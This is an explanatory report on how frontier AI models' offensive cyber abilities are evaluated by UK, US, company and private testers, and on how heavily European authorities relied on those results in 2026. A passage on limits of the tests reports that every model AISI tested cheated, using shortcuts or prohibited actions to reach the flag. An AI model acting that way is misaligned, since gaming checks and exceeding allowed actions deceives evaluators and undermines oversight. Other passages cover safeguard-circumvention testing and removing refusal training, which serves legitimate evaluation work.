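# Whether European cybersecurity assessment of frontier AI models depends too heavily on American and British evaluators

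## What is a cybersecurity evaluation of a frontier AI model, and who carries them out?

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The following Monday the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test results for the model, while the European Union had none. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, which had no access to test the model, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic.

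Mythos Preview is a frontier model, a term that the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses for the most advanced AI models available or under development. Such models are general-purpose, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Nobody can determine that kind of skill from a model's design, so testers have to give the model tasks. A cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well a model performs tasks used in attacking or defending computer systems. Most of these tasks involve finding a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and then writing an exploit, the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. Governments are both worried by this ability and interested in it, because defenders look for the same flaws to repair them.

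### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with access. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published, and any customer can query a model on sale. Before release, a tester needs the developer's consent, and the kind of access matters as much as the date. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, AISI set out what it wanted from developers:

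- a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch other safeguards on and off
- access for fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples
- regular conversations with the company's own evaluation staff

It also wanted guarantees that the company would not log the tests, since a developer that has seen the questions could train for them.

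Evaluators usually have little time. In that early account, AISI expected light automated tests to take a few days, a standard evaluation one to two weeks, and a deep one with human experts several weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of that OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. An evaluator can work at this speed only if it has written and checked its tasks beforehand.

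Evaluators try to choose those tasks by working backwards from a way of doing harm. They ask who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and which missing piece a model could supply. The tasks need to cover different branches of cybersecurity because AISI found that performance can vary greatly between them, so a low score in one doesn't rule out a high score in another. In a common format, the capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness. The flag might be in a file on a web server whose login page mishandles certain input. If the model produces the flag, it must have broken into the system. AISI grades its tasks from a level suited to technical non-experts up to expert level. They require skills such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

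A capture-the-flag task tests skills in isolation, but real intruders chain dozens of steps together across many machines. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks where it can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a mock corporate network where the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

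AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its newest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on it cost $168 in model usage, according to Constantin. On those figures, preparing a range costs far more than running a model on it, and a newcomer would have to pay for that preparation before testing anything.

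A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators next wrap it in a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and lets the model try again. AISI's framework for building such tests, Inspect, is open source, so any European body can use it. Evaluators also set a computing budget, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

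These choices are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Other methods include better prompts, fine-tuning and breaking any safeguards the developer has left on. With too little elicitation, the score is too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight token budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. It used AISI data from tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones, and found that small budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do. AISI sometimes accepts that distortion so that it can compare results from different years. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledged that the cap hides part of the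 ability of recent models. Scores can also be too high if testers refine prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, so AISI keeps a separate set of tasks for each purpose.

A model can act differently each time it attempts a task, so a single run proves little. AISI typically runs a model five times on each capture-the-flag task and ten times on a range, then reports how often the model succeeded. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its first ten attempts. How much a success rate like that matters depends on how many times an attacker can fail without being noticed, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

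Evaluators score a capture-the-flag task simply by checking whether the model produced the flag. On a range, they count completed steps, which shows how close a failed attempt came to finishing. To relate results to the time human experts need, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrower suite and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This figure applies only to tasks similar to AISI's own, attempted under the 2.5-million-token cap.

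The hardest part is judging from a score how a model would perform in real attacks. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but left open how it would perform against well-defended ones. Failures can also be misleading. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, which showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment, and a later version of the same model finished the range. Zero Energy is somewhat closer to real conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

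A score alone is of limited use to anyone who does not know the model version, the budget, the safeguard settings and the defences in the cyber range. The evaluator knows all of these, but a government that did no testing knows only what the evaluator chooses to publish or share.

### Three jobs that go by the name of testing

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone its safeguards did not stop, so evaluators prefer to switch the safeguards off. AISI did this on Zero Energy, and it cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

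Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get round a model's protections while they are on, for example by disguising a harmful request as a harmless one. A regulator needs results from both capability and safeguard tests, because a very capable model with strong protections may pose less danger than a weaker one with none. The European Commission's Action Plan includes an EU evaluation capacity that would assess both a model's capabilities and the provider's measures to reduce risk.

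A power company or a hospital may instead test a model as a defensive tool, to learn whether it finds real weaknesses in the organisation's systems and helps staff fix them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for this purpose. The Commission plans a shared European platform for such trials, on which participants would bring their own access to models, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their own methods. It says that the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and that the two kinds of work require "different skills and resources".

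Mixing these jobs up makes news about access hard to interpret. By September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA had. If the model's safeguards were on, ENISA could learn a good deal about its value to defenders, but much less about what an attacker could do with a version without them.

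### The bodies involved

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models by arrangement with their developers and is not a regulator.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and according to SSTI, it gained a new priority when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate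 as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it announced agreements under its previous name with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. Its standing has since become less certain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

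In the EU, legal authority and technical work belong to different bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to such models for evaluation and to fine providers that do not comply. ENISA, a separate EU agency, issues guidance, runs shared services such as the EU's vulnerability database and helps member states cooperate, but it does not supervise the companies that build models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is to develop the planned testing platform with ENISA. CERT-EU helps protect the EU institutions' own networks.

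National cybersecurity agencies answer to their own governments. One is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which was in talks with Anthropic in April. Some member states have also founded bodies specifically for AI. The Decoder mentions France's INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety launched in early 2025, and Spain's AESIA, which monitors the safe deployment of AI.

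Private evaluators range from non-profits to commercial security firms. METR, a US research non-profit, estimates the length of software tasks that AI models can complete unaided. SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, sells security expertise. EU policy gives such outsiders a formal role. Under the Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, they are to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

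The companies' own teams see a model first and know it best. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, published technical details of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But these teams work for the firm that wants to sell the model, which is the main reason for outsiders to repeat the evaluation. An outside evaluation can contradict a company's reassurance, but it can also confirm a warning. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and AISI's results on Zero Energy supported that rating.

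In this debate the United Kingdom counts as an outsider, although it is in Europe, because it left the EU in 2020 and AISI is part of a British ministry. When the European Commission observes that most leading pre-release evaluators are "based outside the EU", it includes AISI as well as the American evaluators. The AI Act gives the Commission powers over companies that place models on the EU market, but not over a foreign government's laboratory. Britain also has closer ties to Washington on this subject. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that the two governments agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing advanced models, including by sharing methods and exchanging staff. It argues that the EU has the legal authority but lacks a tester that companies and security agencies would trust with a sensitive model.

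AISI publishes many of its results, and one of its stated aims is to share findings with allies. But EU bodies have no legal right to its unpublished findings and no say in which models it tests next.

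## What have British, American and company testers measured, and how reliable are the results?

In April 2026 AISI reported the first AI model to take over a weakly defended simulated network. By December it had reported two models that took over a better protected simulated network in every completed run. CAISI, the developers and private security firms published results on other tasks. These results leave little doubt that frontier models became much better at attacking computer systems during the year. The results are weaker evidence of how often a model would succeed against a real, defended network, and they seldom show which of two leading models is stronger.

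### AISI's results from April to December

AISI calls a task "apprentice" level if it suits someone with one to three years of cybersecurity experience, and "expert" level if it calls for ten years or more. Models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time when allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

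Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher one.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

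OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. On the hardest, expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, AISI measured an average success rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, Digital Today reported. Little more than two weeks earlier, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73%. The reason for the change is unclear, but revised tasks, fresh runs or a different setup could each explain it. The 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time includes only eight expert-level tasks. With five attempts at each of eight tasks, one more success raises the average by 2.5 percentage points.

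The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the lower figure and GPT-5.5's, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers which model is better at expert tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as similar in ability, which is all the evidence supports.

By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to separate the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt on Zero Energy, AISI's newest range. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is, and it notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts. Still, the failure is good evidence that the new range is harder,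 because GPT-5.6 Sol had done best on The Last Ones.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time for a successful run was 15.4 hours, against 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. The widely reported figure of 5 hours 18 minutes is for the fastest run. Some coverage compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range, which is a different task from solving it.

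AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This matters because Zero Energy has no planted route for a model to recognise.

However, AISI set up the range with more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence about moving through a network from inside but poor evidence about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

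### What ten attempts can establish

A simple calculation shows how much a result such as three successes in ten can support. Suppose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of completing a range, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten attempts succeed. The true value of *p* is unknown, but some values fit the observed result badly. If *p* were below about 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The range between those values, 7% to 65%, is the 95% confidence interval.

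The table applies this calculation to AISI's published results.

| Model | Cyber range | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
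| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Three successes are enough to prove that the first version of Mythos Preview could complete the attack without human help. Even at a 7% success rate, ten attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures.

The same numbers don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better than the first version, because their intervals overlap heavily. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Likewise, three completions against none would be weak evidence that Mythos Preview surpassed Opus 4.6. The stronger evidence is that Mythos Preview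 got six steps further on average.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. If a second team ran the newer checkpoint ten more times and also saw six successes, the combined interval would shrink from 26–88% to 36–81%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would give 21–40%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-budget attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, so AISI could run a hundred itself for about $8,500. In an earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI acknowledged that its samples were "too few to precisely estimate true success rates".

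A second team is most useful for finding errors that every run shares. All the Zero Energy runs had the same misconfiguration, and more runs on the same setup would have had it too. A team that borrowed the range could check AISI's scaffold, prompts and scoring, and might spot the faulty setup. A team that built its own range could also test whether the result depends on the network used. Confidence intervals from ten attempts on one network don't show how much results would vary across networks. The supply of networks is also narrow. SpecterOps, which worked on Zero Energy, also designed and built the ranges used in AISI's earlier research, according to an AISI statement it quotes (SpecterOps, 2026).

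### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes reliably, which is the measure it applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

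The estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other teams found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement is reassuring, but Lyptus Research used METR's method, so a flaw in that method could affect both results.

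Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *The AI security landscape* that the latest models' results do not reflect a sudden jump in capability. AISI's tasks are too easy to resolve the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks cannot show how much further its ability extends.

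The computing budget also changes the estimate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, since it exceeds the length of the longest task AISI described in May. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. A government that quotes "4.7 months" without the token limit therefore leaves out a test setting that would change the figure.

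### What CAISI has published

CAISI's cyber results from 2026 mainly concern Chinese open-weight models, with American models included for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail. It uses two public benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, called ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it demonstrates, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a platform developed by Arizona State University.

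| Model | ExploitBench, % of capabilities achieved | CTF-Archive, % of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard errors, and a 95% interval extends about two of them in each direction. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is far too large to be chance. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 is ahead by 4.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points, so the true order could easily be the reverse. AISI also found a near tie on expert capture-the-flag tasks. A single overall ranking can mislead because Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known flaws in V8 into exploits, while the two models were close on a broader mix of puzzles.

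CAISI disabled the external filters on the American models but not the refusals that developers had trained into them. It therefore may not have seen everything a fully unrestricted version could do. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and any laboratory with enough computing power could do the same to check that part of the work. Public benchmarks make such checks easier, but their solutions may also appear in a model's training data.

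AISI has in effect provided one such check. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI reached the same conclusion with its own narrow tasks, but on its cyber ranges GLM-5.2 performed more like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The two agencies roughly agree on the model's ability, and the remaining difference comes from the tasks they gave it.

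In July the agencies jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to CAISI's (2026) assessment, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. With so few attempts, its true success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from below 1% to 45%. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. The agencies called these findings preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

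That assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report from earlier the same month. The difference is nearly three times the published standard error for GLM-5.2, so a change in setup or scoring is a more likely cause than chance. It is much smaller than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, but it would matter if two models had similar scores or if a rule took effect at a fixed score.

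### What developers and security firms add

Developers see more of a model than outsiders do, and they decide what to publish. OpenAI concluded in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which it defines as the ability, when suitably equipped, to discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The Zero Energy results that support the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra relate to one criterion for that rating, the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

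Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges with no planted flaws, grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is disclosing them to the organisations responsible.

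These findings make it harder to dismiss the range results as skill at artificial puzzles. They also complicate the "Critical" rating. Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI refers to "many well-protected systems" and AISI counts Zero Energy as hardened. These statements can all be true, because a network can have good security controls and still fall short of the best protection available. Comparing the labels alone could therefore suggest a contradiction or an agreement that doesn't exist.

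Commercial interest can distort such findings in both directions. A developer may play down a danger that would delay a release, or exaggerate one because a reputation for dangerous ability can attract customers. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, some critics dismissed the step as publicity. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing for Project Glasswing, said that its partners had found "many thousands" of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, but the severity ratings were estimates.

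The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview was weaker at tasks requiring judgement. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at lower cost. XBOW measured what a security team would gain per dollar, which government capability tests do not show.

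Tests by the consultancy Booz Allen give more reason for scepticism. Nearly every model it tested did well against a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One library is a small sample, and GPT-6 Astra's discoveries show that some models can find such flaws, but the contrast suggests that success on planted flaws overstates a model's ability to find real ones. Irregular's real-system challenges and Zero Energy avoid that problem.

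### Limits of the tests

The largest gap in AISI's evidence is that no security team watched the Zero Energy network or responded to the attack, although the network has automated security controls. The test therefore could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage in a live network. AISI also left out cloud systems and real users, and it made the range smaller than most corporate networks. The small size could make the test harder than reality, because an attacker has fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search.

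Irregular has published a little evidence on detection. In the evasion category of its shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the category for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the success rate rose from 85% to 100%. Models may therefore be improving more slowly at avoiding defenders than at breaking into systems. The set has only 22 challenges across all categories, which is too few to be reassuring, so the question needs a proper test.

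Limits on token budgets, by contrast, make models look weaker than they are. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI co-wrote, reports the same pattern on two ranges, with no sign of a plateau. A well-funded attacker could therefore exceed a published score by spending more, and AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a lower bound.

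The results are also uncertain because they depend on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. Booz Allen found that adding an inexpensive piece of software around the models overturned its own ranking of them. AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A difference between two laboratories' scores may therefore reflect their engineers' skill.

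Cheating can make a score too high, because automatic scoring can count a shortcut as evidence of a skill the model never used. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all used shortcuts or prohibited actions to reach the flag in AISI's tests. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* says the institute found such behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations. To catch it, evaluators have to read the record of what the model did, which outsiders cannot do if they have only the published success rate. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, to help evaluators read these records.

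Results also go out of date quickly. In April the best model finished a weakly defended range in three of ten attempts, and in November a new model finished a much better protected one in every attempt. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but its first published results cover only OpenAI's models and don't show how the latest models from Anthropic or Google compare.

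## How much do European assessments rest on those results?

Between April and August 2026, European authorities issued a series of warnings about AI and cybersecurity. Most of them relied on AISI or American companies for their claims about what frontier models can do. Only CERT-EU described a test of its own, and it published no figures.

### From a warning to banks back to ten test runs

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), published on 7 July, described the new models as "able to carry out fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". On the same day, Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), told the chief executives of the largest euro area banks to take immediate measures in line with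 the warning and to submit an action plan by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

The ESRB cites no test in the warning. It refers to its own analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which says more cautiously that the models "are reported to be" highly capable. A footnote in the note explains that "fully automated" means only that AI agents in a pipeline can carry out the attack without human intervention, not that the entire attack chain is autonomous. The ESRB left both qualifications out of the warning.

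As evidence, the note cites "official benchmarks" from AISI, meaning The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. This is the only measurement of a model's ability that the ESRB cites in its analysis. Although the note calls the benchmarks official, AISI's tests have no formal standing in the EU. The ESRB also copied AISI's description of the range almost word for word, including "we estimate" before the 20 hours a human would need. A reader could easily take "we" to mean the ESRB and think it had made a separate estimate.

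In an appendix, the ESRB reprints a chart from AISI's 13 May post. The chart is based on AISI's ten-attempt tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The ESRB mentions neither the success rates nor the absence of defenders.

The ESRB's main comparison also makes the jump look larger than it was, because it sets an average against a best result. The ESRB says that models from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, while the latest models "are able to complete all steps". The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%.

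The evidence available in June therefore supported a narrower claim than the one in the warning. AISI's results on Zero Energy, its better protected range, came closer to the ESRB's wording, but they appeared only in November. The overstatement probably did the banks little harm, because Buch asked for faster patching, closer monitoring and the replacement of outdated systems, all of which also help against ordinary attackers. An exaggerated claim would do more damage if a supervisor used it to set a precise requirement, such as the number of days a bank has to install a patch.

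### What other authorities relied on

The European Commission used AISI's work more carefully. In the first footnote of its Action Plan, it cites AISI's time-horizon estimates to show that AI capabilities continue to advance. It writes that the length of tasks models can handle has been doubling "over months rather than years" and that the pace "may be getting faster". This wording is as cautious as AISI's own account. The footnote omits the token limit and the required success rate, but it doesn't need them because it gives no exact doubling time.

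The Commission's next two footnotes cite EU bodies. One cites CERT-EU for the claim that AI already available can strengthen Europe's defences, and the other cites ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* for the claim that AI is already a defining element of the threat landscape. ENISA published that report in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot include measurements of that model. A threat report also describes what attackers do, and they may use only part of what a model can do. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026), neither ENISA nor ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had published an official position on Mythos by 29 May 2026.

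Most of the figures in CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published on 21 April, come from American companies. The most striking is from Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, where Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. CERT-EU also cites CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from real critical vulnerabilities. The best AI agents at first exploited 13% of them, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for its GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of that rise could come from OpenAI's test setup, since different testers produced the two figures.

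CERT-EU also cites Google's estimate that attackers now exploit a flaw seven days before a patch exists, on average, whereas in 2018 they took 63 days. That average covers attackers with and without AI, so it does not show how much AI contributed. CERT-EU mentions AISI only to support its advice that basic defences still matter.

Germany's BSI was open about how little it could check. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, says the BSI had not tested Mythos Preview itself but had learned how it works from talks with Anthropic's developers. In August the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service warned that attackers increasingly use advanced models to automate their work. OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an AI-generated summary, links this warning to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic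 in which AI agents exploited vulnerabilities on their own. Such incidents are useful evidence from outside a test, but they also come from American companies.

France's government incident response team, CERT-FR, was more sceptical before Mythos Preview appeared. CERT-FR (2026) judged most generative AI systems too unstable and too limited to find unknown flaws quickly and in large numbers. It cited other publications in support and noted that recent progress might change this assessment. Anthropic's announcement soon made that judgement outdated for the most capable models. An authority that relies on published results learns of a large improvement in ability only after somebody else has measured it and decided to publish.

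The French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber complained in *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (May 2026) that information about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners, and that the few secondary sources were all American or British. It accepted AISI's results as confirmation of a significant improvement, but made its conclusion subject to an independent European second opinion.

National financial supervisors also spoke up early. Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026) reports that on 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said Mythos "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in banks' software. Three weeks later the German regulator BaFin announced targeted inspections of financial firms, according to Reuters' *Germany’s finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid ‘substantial’ AI risks*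 (2026). Such statements are hard to trace because speakers seldom name their sources.

The sources of Buch's ECB letter are easier to trace. The letter includes no measurements, and its footnotes point to the ESRB's warning and CERT-EU's advisory. Its annex lists 13 guidance documents, of which five are British and only two come from EU bodies.

| Document | Main basis for its claims about model ability | Own test of a model |
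|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU advisory, April | Results published by American companies | Yes, without figures |
| BSI statement, April | Talks with Anthropic | None |
| Campus Cyber paper, May | Anthropic, its partners and AISI | None reported |
| ESRB warning, June | The ESRB's own note | None reported |
| ESRB note, July | AISI's tests on The Last Ones | None reported |
| ECB letter by Buch, July | The ESRB warning and CERT-EU advisory | None reported |
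| European Commission Action Plan, July | AISI's time horizons, CERT-EU and ENISA | None reported |

### Six documents, one measurement

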